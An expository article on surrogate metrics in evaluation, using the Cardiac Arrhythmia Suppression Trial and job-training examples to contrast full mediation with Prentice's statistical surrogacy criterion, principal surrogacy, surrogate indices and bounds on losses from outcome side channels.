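# Mediation through a surrogate metric as a requirement for robust evaluation

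## Treatments, surrogates and causal graphs

A surrogate metric is a quantity that an evaluator measures in place of the outcome that matters. Evaluators use surrogates when the outcome is slow, costly or impossible to observe. Cancer researchers measure tumour shrinkage because survival takes years to observe, and economists look at earnings one year after a job-training course because a career takes decades. *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms* (Chetty and Imai, 2025) quotes a New York City official who wanted early predictions about a new workforce programme because government does not "have the luxury of waiting 10 years to report solid outcomes".

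A treatment (T) can improve a surrogate score (S) while leaving the outcome (Y) unchanged or making it worse. Under one proposed condition, optimising the surrogate is safe only if the treatment affects the outcome solely through it. A treatment here is anything someone evaluates or chooses, such as a drug, a programme, a policy or a change to a model.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

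A heart attack (myocardial infarction) often damages the heart's muscle and its electrical system. This commonly causes ventricular extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has had time to fill. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias*, a philosophical paper that retells the case, explains that extra beats worried doctors because they weaken the pumping of blood and can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a disordered quivering that stops the circulation. Ventricular arrhythmia was also associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from cardiac complications, as Fleming and DeMets report in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996).

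Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats. The US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias, and eventually more than 200,000 people a year in the United States took them. No trial had yet tested whether reducing the extra beats reduced deaths. The Japanese *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* states that doctors prescribed such drugs without verified evidence that they reduced sudden death.

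Here T is the drug rather than a placebo. S is the number of extra heartbeats per hour recorded by a Holter monitor, a portable recorder of the heart's rhythm, and a lower number counts as better. Y is survival.

To fill the gap, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) recruited patients who had survived a heart attack, who had six or more extra beats an hour, and whose arrhythmia caused mild symptoms or none. Doctors first gave the patients a study drug and checked the Holter recording. By 30 March 1989 the trial had recruited 2,309 people, and one of the three drugs had suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 (75 percent). Only those 1,727 were then randomised to drug or placebo, so every patient in the comparison had already shown an improvement in S on one of the study drugs.

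After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 percent), against 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 percent). The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives a relative risk of 2.5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count, which NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarises, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). About two-thirds of these deaths came from arrhythmia, and more of those occurred on the drugs, even though the drugs had reduced arrhythmia on the recorder.

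Moricizine stayed in testing longer but did no better. *Clock-Modulating Activities of the Anti-Arrhythmic Drug Moricizine* reports that mortality rose in the first two weeks of treatment and that long-term survival did not improve.

The drugs killed patients, but the reason is less certain. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, a later review, attributes the deaths to the drugs' use in hearts with scarred muscle and a poor residual blood supply. The result is also limited in scope, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for later applying it to kinds of heart disease that CAST never studied.

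### Four ways for a surrogate to fail

Fleming and DeMets, both biostatisticians, drew a general diagnosis from CAST and a long list of similar disappointments. "A correlate does not a surrogate make," Fleming and DeMets write. An evaluator needs the treatment's effect on the surrogate to predict its effect on the outcome, which is a much stronger condition than correlation. They sketch four ways in which the prediction can break down:

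- The surrogate lies off the causal pathway of the disease. Extra beats might merely mark a badly scarred heart, in which case silencing them leaves the scar and the risk where they were.
- The disease does its harm along several pathways, and the treatment acts only on the one that runs through the surrogate. If extra beats cause some deaths and a failing pump causes others, a drug that stops the beats saves fewer people than the correlation promises.
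- The treatment works along a pathway that misses the surrogate, or the surrogate is too insensitive to register the effect. A good treatment then looks useless. In a trial of interferon-gamma for children with chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder, the drug cut recurrent serious infections by 70 percent and had no detectable effect on either surrogate (superoxide production and the killing of bacteria). The original design of that trial would have measured only the surrogates.
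- The treatment has mechanisms of its own that are independent of the disease. Fleming and DeMets think this is usually the most plausible explanation, and they call such mechanisms insidious because people so often fail to anticipate or recognise them.

Whether a surrogate can be trusted depends on the treatment as well as the disease, because a treatment can also affect the outcome through mechanisms independent of the surrogate. Fleming and DeMets cite a pooled analysis of 50 randomised trials of early cholesterol treatments, which lowered cholesterol by 10 percent on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 percent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent, and overall mortality was 1 percent higher. In a later Scandinavian trial, however, the drug simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25 percent and total mortality by 30 percent.

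The two authors offer only a guess at which failures were at work in CAST, since even in retrospect nobody fully understood the disease or the drugs. They are clearer about the most favourable setting, in which the surrogate lies on the only causal pathway of the disease and the treatment's entire effect on the outcome passes through it. Even then, noisy measurement of the surrogate can hide part of a real benefit, and a change in the surrogate that is too small or too brief can suggest a benefit that does not occur. Their example of the second risk was the protease inhibitors then in trials against HIV, which produced large but short-lived falls in the amount of virus in the blood.

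### The vocabulary of causal graphs

A directed acyclic graph makes these patterns exact. It consists of variables joined by arrows, also called edges. An arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B, and no route along the arrows ever returns to its starting point. For the trial, the graph has an arrow from the drug to the count of extra beats. Behind the arrows stand functions. In the notation of Chetty and Imai, with S in place of their letter M for "mediator",

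S = f_S(T, η) and Y = f_Y(S, T, ε),

where η and ε stand for chance and for every influence that the graph leaves out.

A directed path is a route that follows the arrows in the direction they point. The doctors reasoned along one such path, from the drug to the extra beats to survival.

A confounder, U, is a variable that influences two others, so that they are correlated even if neither affects the other. Damage from the heart attack is a plausible confounder in the trial, because it produces extra beats and can also kill by other means. Randomising who took the drug means that no confounder links T to Y, apart from accidental imbalance, but U can still link S to Y even in a perfectly run trial because the extra beats were not assigned at random.

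A collider is a variable that two arrows enter. If an analyst compares only cases in which the collider has the same value, its two causes become associated even if they are independent across all cases. The count of extra beats is a collider for the drug and the heart damage. Among patients with five extra beats an hour, those on the drug probably have worse heart damage, since the drug is lowering their count.

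An intervention, written do(S = s), sets S to a chosen value s and removes every arrow that normally enters it. E[Y | S = 0] is average survival among patients who happen to have no extra beats, while E[Y | do(S = 0)] is average survival if someone could suppress the extra beats in every patient without changing anything else. Because of U, these two quantities generally differ. Most of the evidence before CAST was observational and concerned E[Y | S = s]. Prescribing flecainide is also an intervention on T, not on S, because the drug changes the number of extra beats but may change other things as well.

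A potential outcome, Y(t), is the outcome an individual would have under treatment t, whether or not it is observed. For a patient who died on flecainide, Y(1) is death, and Y(0), the outcome the patient would have had on placebo, can never be known. Comparing randomised arms gives an estimate of the average difference between Y(1) and Y(0) across patients, but not the difference for any one patient. Similarly, Y(t, s) is the outcome with the treatment set to t and the surrogate set to s.

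### The chain and the extra edge

The doctors who prescribed these drugs had, in effect, a chain in mind:

T → S → Y

The drug reduces extra beats, and fewer extra beats improve survival. Now keep both arrows and add a third:

T → S → Y, together with T → Y

Here the drug also affects survival without going through the count of extra beats. The new arrow is "direct" only relative to the variables on the graph. It may represent a long series of biological steps that the graph omits, such as the drug's action on scarred muscle. The chain instead has Y = f_Y(S, ε), without T as an input, a condition called full mediation.

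Any causal path from the treatment to the outcome that avoids the surrogate is an outcome side channel, and the part of the treatment's effect that travels along it is the direct effect. (A metric side channel is a different fault. It runs from the treatment to the score and avoids the quality behind the score, as would happen if a drug weakened the electrical signal so that the recorder missed beats.)

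On the final count in CAST, encainide and flecainide raised mortality by about 4.8 deaths per 100 patients. Suppose, for simplicity, that the effects of suppressing extra beats and of the side channel add up. If suppression saved nobody, the side channel caused all 4.8 deaths. If suppression saved one patient in 100, the side channel caused 5.8. Comparing mortality in the two arms reveals only the sum of the two effects, not the size of each. The chain without the extra arrow could produce the same result only if suppressing extra beats were itself deadly.

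The extra edge T → Y explains only some of the failures that Fleming and DeMets warn about. A treatment has this outcome side channel if it bypasses the surrogate or has unintended mechanisms. But when the surrogate merely marks the disease, the fault is a missing arrow from S to Y. When the disease harms the patient along several pathways, it confounds S and Y and makes the arrow between them look stronger than it is. Deleting T → Y fixes neither of these problems. DeMets therefore lists two requirements in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*: the surrogate must predict the clinical outcome, and it must capture all the effects of the intervention on that outcome.

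The worry about optimising a score arose separately, in monetary policy. Goodhart's law holds that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote this in a paper that the Reserve Bank of Australia published in 1975, according to the trade publication Central Banking.

In the arrhythmia case, the regularity was the link between few extra beats and survival, and the pressure came from prescribing drugs to lower the count. Goodhart's sentence gives no mechanism for the collapse. Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, gives a causal one, tracing every Goodhart problem to some misunderstanding of how an intervention, a target and a measurement affect one another. Failing to notice an outcome side channel is one such misunderstanding, and it is the problem that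 the statistics of surrogate endpoints and the writing on Goodhart's law have in common.

An evaluator might reward S by approving the drug that most reduces extra beats, or by funding the course that most raises earnings after a year. If the arrow T → Y were guaranteed to be absent for everything the evaluator might choose, how would that help?

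## What full mediation means and how it differs from statistical surrogacy

Full mediation means that if someone set the surrogate to a fixed value, changing the treatment would not change the outcome. In a causal graph, this is a missing arrow from treatment to outcome. Statisticians who validate surrogate endpoints usually check instead whether the treatment still helps to predict the outcome once they know the surrogate. Neither condition implies the other, although published work often treats them as one.

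### The definition of full mediation

In terms of the potential outcome Y(t, s), with treatment t and surrogate value s, full mediation means that

Y(t, s) = Y(s) for every individual, every t and every s.

Under full mediation, the causal graph has no arrow from the treatment T to the outcome Y. For example, if a cardiologist could hold a heart patient at exactly two extra beats an hour, flecainide would not change whether that patient survived. The same would be true at any other count.

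Under this definition, full mediation must hold for each individual, not just on average. If a drug's side effects kill one patient and save another without changing either patient's number of extra beats, the average direct effect is zero, but the arrow from T to Y is still there. The definition doesn't restrict confounding, so full mediation can hold even if heart damage affects both the extra beats and survival.

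### Total, direct and indirect effects

Write S(1) for the surrogate value an individual would have if treated, and S(0) for the value if untreated. The total effect of the treatment is then

Y(1) − Y(0) = Y(1, S(1)) − Y(0, S(0)).

The treatment and the surrogate both change between the two terms. Chetty and Imai's lecture sets out three effects that hold one of them still:

- The controlled direct effect at s is Y(1, s) − Y(0, s). The treatment changes, and everyone's surrogate stays at the same chosen value s.
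- The natural direct effect is Y(1, S(t)) − Y(0, S(t)). The treatment changes, and each individual keeps the surrogate value that he or she would have under treatment t.
- The natural indirect effect is Y(t, S(1)) − Y(t, S(0)). The treatment stays at t, and the surrogate moves from its untreated value to its treated value.

Researchers usually report averages of these quantities. The total effect equals the natural indirect effect at t = 1 plus the natural direct effect at t = 0, because Y(1, S(0)) appears in both with opposite signs and cancels. Controlled direct effects do not add up in this way.

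One of the lecture's examples uses data on Taiwanese families whose first child is a girl. T is whether the second child is a boy, S is whether the family ends up with more than two children, and Y is whether the eldest girl goes to university. A brother may take family resources away from her, which is a direct effect. But parents who have a son tend to have fewer children afterwards, which leaves more for each child. This indirect effect helps her. The controlled direct effect is the effect of having a brother if every family stopped at two children. The natural direct effect is the effect of having a brother if each family had the number of children it would have had if the second child were, say, a boy.

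The controlled direct effect can also vary with the value of the surrogate. Suppose Y = bT + cS + dTS, plus noise. The controlled direct effect at S = s is then b + ds. If b = −2 and d = 1, the effect is zero at s = 2 and three at s = 5. An evaluator who checked only s = 2 would wrongly conclude that the treatment had no direct effect.

Under full mediation, every controlled and natural direct effect is zero, so the natural indirect effect equals the total effect. The natural effects depend on Y(1, S(0)), the outcome for a treated person with the surrogate value they would have had untreated, which nobody can observe. Chetty and Imai point out that these effects remain unknown even after an experimenter randomises both T and S. Full mediation removes this difficulty because Y(1, S(0)) then equals Y(S(0)), the outcome without treatment.

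### Prentice's criterion

The statistical condition comes from a different problem, which arose in the 1980s when trialists wanted to know when they could use an earlier endpoint in place of death. Several defined a surrogate as a measurement that correlates well enough with the true endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition, under which a variable is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. He chose this yes-or-no link because a requirement about the size of the effect would have been much harder to apply.

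To make the definition usable, Prentice turned it into a condition on death rates. At every moment of follow-up, patients with the same surrogate history must have the same death rate whichever treatment they received. For a single surrogate and a single outcome, this says that Y is statistically independent of T given S:

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

It follows that the chance of any outcome y under treatment t is

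P(Y = y | T = t) = Σ P(Y = y | S = s) × P(S = s | T = t),

where the sum runs over the values of s. The treatment appears only in the last factor. If it does not alter the distribution of the surrogate, it cannot alter the distribution of the outcome, so any effect on Y must come with an effect on S.

The reverse inference, from an effect on S to an effect on Y, also requires that S carry some information about Y and that the changes in S not cancel out. They would cancel out if a treatment moved some patients to safer values and others to more dangerous ones in exactly offsetting numbers. Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's working criteria match his own definition only when the endpoints are binary.

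The criterion is hard to meet. Prentice discusses mammography trials in which a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer might stand in for death from breast cancer. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis had almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women died at the same rate after the diagnosis. Broadening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

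Whether a variable qualifies also depends on the treatments being compared. A series of blood pressure readings might qualify in a trial of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of cholesterol drugs. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogate endpoints, and cited the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which improvements in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol did not reduce deaths from coronary heart disease as expected. Lowering a risk factor may take years to give its full benefit and may never undo earlier damage, so patients with the same cholesterol reading can face different risks in the two arms. A recent checklist for trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, describes the criteria as "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice".

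Prentice explained the criterion in causal language. When tumour shrinkage stands in for survival, he wrote, the treatments must not affect mortality differently "via pathways that bypass the primary tumour mass", as a toxic drug might. Later authors have read this as a definition of full mediation. Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, refer to a "full mediation criterion". Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, write that the assumption rules out a direct effect of T on Y.

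In *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, Chen (2026) distinguishes full mediation from statistical surrogacy. In a randomised experiment, full mediation implies the statistical criterion if no unmeasured variable influences both the surrogate S and the outcome Y. If there is such a variable, full mediation can hold even though the criterion fails.

### Full mediation can hold when the criterion fails

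Two coin tosses are enough to show this. Let T be a job-training course that people take or skip on the toss of a fair coin, and let U be family connections, which half of the population has, independently of T. S is having a job after one year, and S = 1 if a person took the course or has connections (or both). Y is earnings ten years later, in units of $10,000 above some minimum, and

Y = S + U.

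A job after one year adds one unit to later earnings, and connections add another. T does not appear in the equation, so the course affects later earnings only by getting people into work, and full mediation holds exactly. The table's four rows are equally likely, and its last column adds a direct effect of 0.5.

| Course (T) | Connections (U) | Job after a year (S) | Y = S + U | Y = S + U + 0.5T |
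|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

When Y = S + U, Prentice's criterion fails. Among people with a job after one year, the average outcome is 1.5 for those who took the course and 2 for those who skipped it, so the outcome still depends on the treatment after accounting for the surrogate. The course has zero direct effect, and its total effect is a gain of half a unit (an average of 1.5 with the course and 1 without). Treating the difference among people with jobs as the direct effect would wrongly suggest that the course does half a unit of harm.

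This happens because S is a collider for the course and the connections. Among people with jobs, everyone who skipped the course must have connections, but only half of those who took it do. This difference in connections accounts for the whole gap of 0.5. Randomising T does not prevent this, because the analyst selects on S after the randomisation.

Chen's own counterexample does the same with continuous variables. Let S = T + U and Y = S + U, with U independent of T. Since U = S − T, the average of Y given S and T is 2S − T. A regression of Y on S and T would therefore give the treatment a coefficient of −1, although it has no direct effect on Y, and the surrogate a coefficient of 2, although raising S by one unit raises Y by only one.

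### A direct effect can exist when the criterion holds

Suppose now that the course also awards a certificate, and that employers pay half a unit more for it:

Y = S + U + 0.5T.

The certificate now raises earnings whether or not it helped anyone find a job in the first year, so there is an outcome side channel. Yet among people with a job after one year, those who took the course and those who skipped it both have average earnings of 2, because the certificate added 0.5 to a group that was 0.5 behind for lack of connections.

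Chen states the criterion for averages, whereas Prentice's version requires the whole distribution of outcomes to match. The distributions here differ, because among people with a job after one year, those who skipped the course all earn 2, while those who took it earn 1.5 or 2.5. A careful analyst could notice this difference in spread. But suppose Y is a yes-or-no outcome, such as owning a home after ten years, which occurs with probability (S + U + 0.5T)/4. Among people with a job after one year, that probability is one half with or without the course. Since the probability of a binary outcome determines its whole distribution, the two distributions are identical, and Prentice's version does not reveal the direct effect either.

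The comparison is possible only at S = 1. Everyone without a job after a year skipped the course, so there is nobody with S = 0 and T = 1 to compare them with. Chen's assumption includes overlap, meaning that both arms must contain cases at the same values of S, and the coin example doesn't satisfy this. We can fix that by changing the example so that the course finds jobs for only half of the people who lack connections, and the certificate brings a bonus of 1/3, but only to people who have a job after one year. At S = 0 everyone earns 0, with or without the course. At S = 1 two thirds of the course-takers have connections, so they average 1 + 2/3 + 1/3 = 2, the same as those who skipped it. Both arms now have cases at both values of S, with equal average earnings at each, but the course still has a direct effect.

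Exact cancellations like these would be a coincidence in practice, but partial cancellation requires no coincidence and can make a large direct effect look small. The Taiwanese data may contain an example. The standard analysis, which assumes that no unmeasured variable affects both family size and the girl's education, puts the natural direct effect of a brother at −0.01 percentage points and the indirect effect at +0.22. This looks almost like full mediation. A second analysis drops that assumption and uses the birth of twins, which enlarges some families for reasons unrelated to the parents' preferences. The direct effect becomes −2.03 points and the indirect effect +2.24, while the total hardly changes. The new estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of about one point each, and are based on the assumption that twins affect university entry only through family size. Still, a conclusion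 of "no direct effect" in these data depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about confounding.

### Principal surrogacy

*Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (Frangakis and Rubin, 2002) addresses the selection problem with a different definition. It groups people by the pair (S(0), S(1)), the surrogate values a person would have without and with the treatment. Each group is a principal stratum. The treatment cannot change a person's stratum, because the pair already covers both possibilities, so comparing treated and untreated people within a stratum is a fair causal comparison. S is a principal surrogate if the treatment has no average effect on the outcome among people whose surrogate it does not change, that is, wherever S(0) = S(1).

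In the coin example, people with connections have a job after a year whether or not they take the course, and people without connections have one only if they take it. With Y = S + U, people with connections earn 2 with or without the course, so S is a principal surrogate even though it fails Prentice's criterion. With the certificate added, they earn 2.5 if they take the course and 2 if they don't, so S is no longer a principal surrogate. In this example, then, S stops being a principal surrogate only when the course has a side channel to earnings.

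Full mediation implies principal surrogacy, because if S(0) and S(1) both equal s, then the treated and untreated outcomes are both Y(s). The converse is false, because principal surrogacy allows direct effects on people whose surrogate changes. If employers paid the certificate bonus only to people without connections, S would still be a principal surrogate, but part of the course's effect on those people would bypass S.

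Gilbert and Hudgens argue for a further condition, average causal sufficiency, which requires that a large enough effect on the surrogate always come with an effect on the outcome. A vaccine developer who wants to use antibody levels as evidence of protection needs to know that a large enough effect on antibodies comes with protection, as well as that the vaccine has no protective effect where antibodies do not change.

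The main objection to principal surrogacy is that nobody can observe which stratum a person belongs to. A trial measures S(1) in treated people and S(0) in untreated people, never both in the same person, so the approach requires additional assumptions. In the HIV vaccine trials that motivated Gilbert and Hudgens, almost nobody on placebo has an HIV-specific immune response, so S(0) is the same for almost everyone. They propose to predict each placebo patient's S(1) from a measurement taken before the trial. This works only if that measurement carries no information about infection beyond what it reveals about the immune response. Margueritte and colleagues observe that most surrogacy criteria in the literature depend on quantities that data cannot identify.

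One conceptual advantage of principal surrogacy is that it doesn't require imagining a surrogate, such as a patient's antibody level, held at a chosen value. *Hard, harder, hardest* explains that principal strata refer only to different settings of the treatment, whereas direct effects refer to settings of both the treatment and the surrogate.

### The proportion of the effect explained

A third approach replaces the yes-or-no question with a percentage. An analyst estimates the treatment's effect on the outcome twice, first without adjusting for the surrogate and then with the adjustment. The proportion explained is

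1 − (adjusted effect ÷ unadjusted effect).

The surrogate "explains" 100 percent of the treatment effect if the effect disappears after adjustment for the surrogate, and none of it if adjustment changes nothing. *Counterfactual Links to the Proportion of Treatment Effect* (Taylor, Wang and Thiébaut, 2005) examined whether this proportion has a causal meaning. The obvious causal interpretation is the indirect effect as a share of the total effect. Another, based on principal stratification, is the share of the total effect that belongs to people whose surrogate the treatment changes.

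The first reading is wrong whenever a confounder links the surrogate and the outcome, because adjusting for S makes the same comparison at equal values of S that gave the wrong answer above. In the coin example without the certificate, the unadjusted effect is 0.5 and the adjusted effect is −0.5, so the proportion explained is 200 percent, when the correct figure is 100 percent. With the certificate, the unadjusted effect is 1 and the adjusted effect is 0, so the proportion explained is 100 percent, but only half of the effect passes through S.

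Even with confounding removed and the causal effects correctly estimated, the ratio of the indirect effect to the total effect is not a true proportion when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. In the twin analysis from Taiwan, the indirect effect is more than ten times the total effect, so the surrogate would "explain" over 1,000 percent of the total while a substantial direct effect works in the opposite direction.

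### Side channels and prediction

In the job course example, suppose an evaluator has only records from before the course existed. In those records, people with a job after one year go on to earn 2, and people without one go on to earn 0. A small trial then shows that the course raises the share of people with a job after one year from one half to all. The evaluator multiplies this increase of one half by the earnings difference of 2 and predicts that the course will raise average earnings by 1.

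The old records are the same with or without the certificate. Without it, full mediation holds and the true gain is 0.5, but the prediction is twice that because the apparent effect of the first-year job in those records includes the benefit of connections. With the certificate, the true gain is 1 and the prediction is exactly right, even though half of the gain does not come through the first-year job.

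Statistical surrogacy holds when, for the treatments under comparison, knowing the treatment T does not help predict the outcome Y once the surrogate S is known. This can happen because errors offset each other. Full mediation requires that a treatment affect the outcome only through S, but it does not by itself provide a correct estimate of how much S affects Y.

The difference matters when the evaluator moves on to another treatment. A rival course might get just as many people into work but steer them towards a declining trade, which directly lowers their earnings by 0.5. The gain predicted from S is still 1, but the true gain is zero. If the direct loss were 1, the rival course would lower earnings while raising employment. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) analyses this kind of reversal, known as the surrogate paradox. The evaluator could not have foreseen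 it from the first course, where the prediction was right only because the certificate happened to be worth as much as the missing connections.

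## Why full mediation closes side channels

The rival job course raised employment but lowered earnings because part of its effect on earnings bypassed the first-year job. Full mediation rules this out. But an evaluator needs three more premises to pick the course that scores best and trust that choice.

### The four premises

1. Full mediation: Y(t, s) = Y(s) for every individual and for every treatment the evaluator might choose.
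2. No surrogate-outcome confounder: no variable influences both S and Y. If the treatment is randomised, a person's S(t) then carries no information about the same person's Y(s).
3. One response function: m(s), the average outcome when someone sets the surrogate to s, is the same for every available treatment.
4. A suitable score: either m is increasing and the better-scoring treatment shifts the whole distribution of S upward, or the evaluator scores the average of m(S) instead of the average of S.

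Within one population, premise 1 already makes m the same for every treatment, because Y(s) does not depend on t. Premise 3 matters when the evaluator learned m elsewhere, from old records or earlier treatments. Economists often do this with a surrogate index, a method from Athey and colleagues that combines several short-term measurements into one prediction of the long-term outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method: the treatment is unconfounded, Prentice's criterion holds, and the old and new data are comparable, meaning that surrogates and outcome are related in the same way in both. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) notes that the last two assumptions both require one relation to stay fixed, across treatment arms for Prentice's criterion and across datasets for comparability.

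In premise 4, shifting the whole distribution upward means that for every level s, at least as many people reach s under the better-scoring treatment as under the other. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance.

### From the premises to the outcome

The average outcome if everyone receives treatment t is the average of Y(t, S(t)). The premises simplify it one step at a time:

E[Y | do(t)] = E[Y(t, S(t))]

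= E[Y(S(t))], by premise 1

= Σ E[Y(s) | S(t) = s] × P(S(t) = s), grouping people by their surrogate value

= Σ E[Y(s)] × P(S(t) = s), by premise 2

= Σ m(s) × P(S = s | do(t)), by premise 3.

The sums run over the values of s. In words, the average outcome under a treatment is the average of m(s) over the distribution of S that the treatment produces. *Causal Reasoning Meets Visual Representation Learning* (2022) gives the same formula for whole distributions of outcomes.

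The formula resembles the one that follows from Prentice's criterion, with m(s) in place of the average outcome among people who happen to have the value s. In the coin example without the certificate, m(s) = s + 0.5, because half the population has connections. The formula then gives the correct averages of 1.5 with the course and 1 without it, even though connections confound S and Y, which violates premise 2.

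Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024) explain this exception in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*. If the outcome is the sum of a part that depends on S and a part that depends on U, the second part is the same under every treatment and cancels when treatments are compared. The derivation can fail when U changes how much S matters. Even in the additive case, the evaluator has to use the true m. On a streaming service, people with more free time both watch more and keep their subscriptions longer, so an estimate from ordinary records overstates the effect of extra viewing on retention. Bibaut and colleagues instead estimate m from many past randomised experiments, by comparing each one's effect on S with its effect on Y.

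Full mediation can even help when nobody randomised the treatment. People choose to smoke, for example, and an unmeasured trait might influence both smoking and lung cancer. The front-door formula, a result due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, covers such cases. In the form that *A Proof of the Front-Door Adjustment Formula* (2018) proves, with this article's letters, it is

P(y | do(t)) = Σ P(s | t) × [Σ P(y | t′, s) × P(t′)],

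where the outer sum runs over s and the inner sum over the treatments t′. The inner sum does the work of m(s). To compute it, an analyst takes people with surrogate value s and averages their outcomes over smokers and non-smokers, weighted by how common each group is in the population. As *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) explains, this isolates the effect of S on Y as long as the treatment blocks every confounding path between them. The unmeasured trait may therefore influence smoking and cancer, but it must not influence S except through smoking.

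The derivation has two consequences. First, treatments with the same distribution of S have the same average outcome. If two courses put the same share of people into work after a year, their participants later earn the same on average, however differently the courses are run.

The second is that, under premise 4, a better score means a better outcome. Suppose S takes the values 0, 1, ..., K. Then

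E[m(S)] = m(0) + Σ [m(k) − m(k − 1)] × P(S ≥ k),

where k runs from 1 to K. If m is increasing, every square bracket is positive. A treatment that raises some of the probabilities P(S ≥ k) and lowers none therefore raises the average outcome. (If the surrogate does not cause the outcome at all, m is flat and a better score gains nothing.) An evaluator who scores the average of m(S) doesn't need m to be increasing, because that score already equals the average outcome. The average of S itself is good enough when m is a rising straight line.

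Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, prove a version of this for targeting policies, which are rules for deciding which customers get which offer. Under the surrogate-index assumptions, every policy has the same value on the index as on the true long-term outcome, so the same policy is best on both. They tested the method at *The Boston Globe*, which had cut the price for some digital subscribers from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The surrogates were six months of revenue and reading behaviour. A policy learned from predicted long-term revenue performed about as well as one learned from the long-term revenue observed later, with no statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that the index ranked offers well for these customers, but it doesn't establish full mediation, since modest direct effects could have left the ranking unchanged.

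Airbnb uses the same idea to get experiment results faster. *Continuous Attribution of Episodical Outcomes for More Efficient and Targeted Online Measurement* (Deng, Du and Matlin, 2022) predicts whether a guest will book from actions on a listing's page, such as reading reviews or checking the calendar. It scores experiments on these predictions, which vary far less than bookings do. From more than 140 past experiments, Deng and colleagues selected 31 search-ranking experiments that had a statistically significant effect on bookings. Across those 31, the effects on the two metrics had a correlation of 97 percent. This selection leaves out any experiment in which the predictions rose but bookings stayed the same, which a side channel of opposite sign could produce.

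### A shortcut with and without a side channel

Suppose the staff of a job-training centre divide one unit of effort between teaching, a, and a shortcut, h, so that a + h = 1. The shortcut is to phone friendly employers and ask them to take people on. S is an employment score after one year, Y is later earnings, and

S = a + 2h and Y = S − c·h.

Phoning raises the score twice as much as teaching does. The constant c is the size of the side channel. If c = 0, a job is equally good for later earnings however a person got it. If c is positive, phoning also directly lowers later earnings, perhaps because the friendly employers are in a declining trade.

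| Use of effort | Score S | Y if c = 0 | Y if c = 0.5 | Y if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All teaching (h = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All phoning (h = 1) | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | −1 |

A manager who maximises the score chooses phoning in every case. With c = 0 this is the right choice, because it doubles later earnings. Phoning is then a more efficient way of doing what the centre exists to do, even if an observer might call it gaming the metric. With c = 3, phoning gives −1, whereas honest teaching would have given 1. The staff do the same thing and get the same score in both cases, so neither their behaviour nor their motives determine whether the shortcut is harmful.

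A side channel is necessary but not sufficient for harm here. Since a = 1 − h, the outcome is Y = 1 + (1 − c)h. Phoning is better than teaching whenever c is below 1, because the gain through the score is larger than the direct loss. At c = 0.5, for example, the side channel exists, but the metric still ranks the better option higher.

We cannot learn c from records made before anyone tried phoning. When h = 0, Y equals S exactly no matter how much the staff taught, so the metric would have a perfect track record in all three cases.

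### How much a side channel can cost

Full mediation is rarely exact, so an evaluator also needs to know how much damage a partial failure can do. If treatments have direct effects, the outcome at a given s depends on the treatment, so let m be the response function under some reference treatment, such as no course at all. For each treatment t, let M(t) be the average of m(S) under t, and let D(t) be the rest of the average outcome:

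E[Y | do(t)] = M(t) + D(t).

D(t) is the average direct effect of t relative to the reference. Chen shows that, in a linear model, an evaluator who scores with the true m misjudges a treatment's total effect by exactly its direct effect.

Now suppose the evaluator picks p, the option with the highest M, although the option with the best average outcome is b. The loss from this choice is

[M(b) + D(b)] − [M(p) + D(p)] = [D(b) − D(p)] − [M(p) − M(b)].

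The last bracket is p's lead over b on the score, which cannot be negative because p has the highest score. The loss is therefore at most D(b) − D(p). So choosing the treatment with the highest average m(S) loses at most the difference between the largest and smallest direct effects among the options.

In the example with c = 3, the direct effect is 0 for teaching and −3 for phoning, so the spread is 3. Phoning raises the score by 1 more than teaching does, so the loss is 3 − 1 = 2, as in the table. The loss approaches the full spread as this lead shrinks. If phoning raised the score by only 1.01 per unit, the manager would still choose it, and Y would be −1.99 instead of the 1 that teaching gives, a loss of 2.99.

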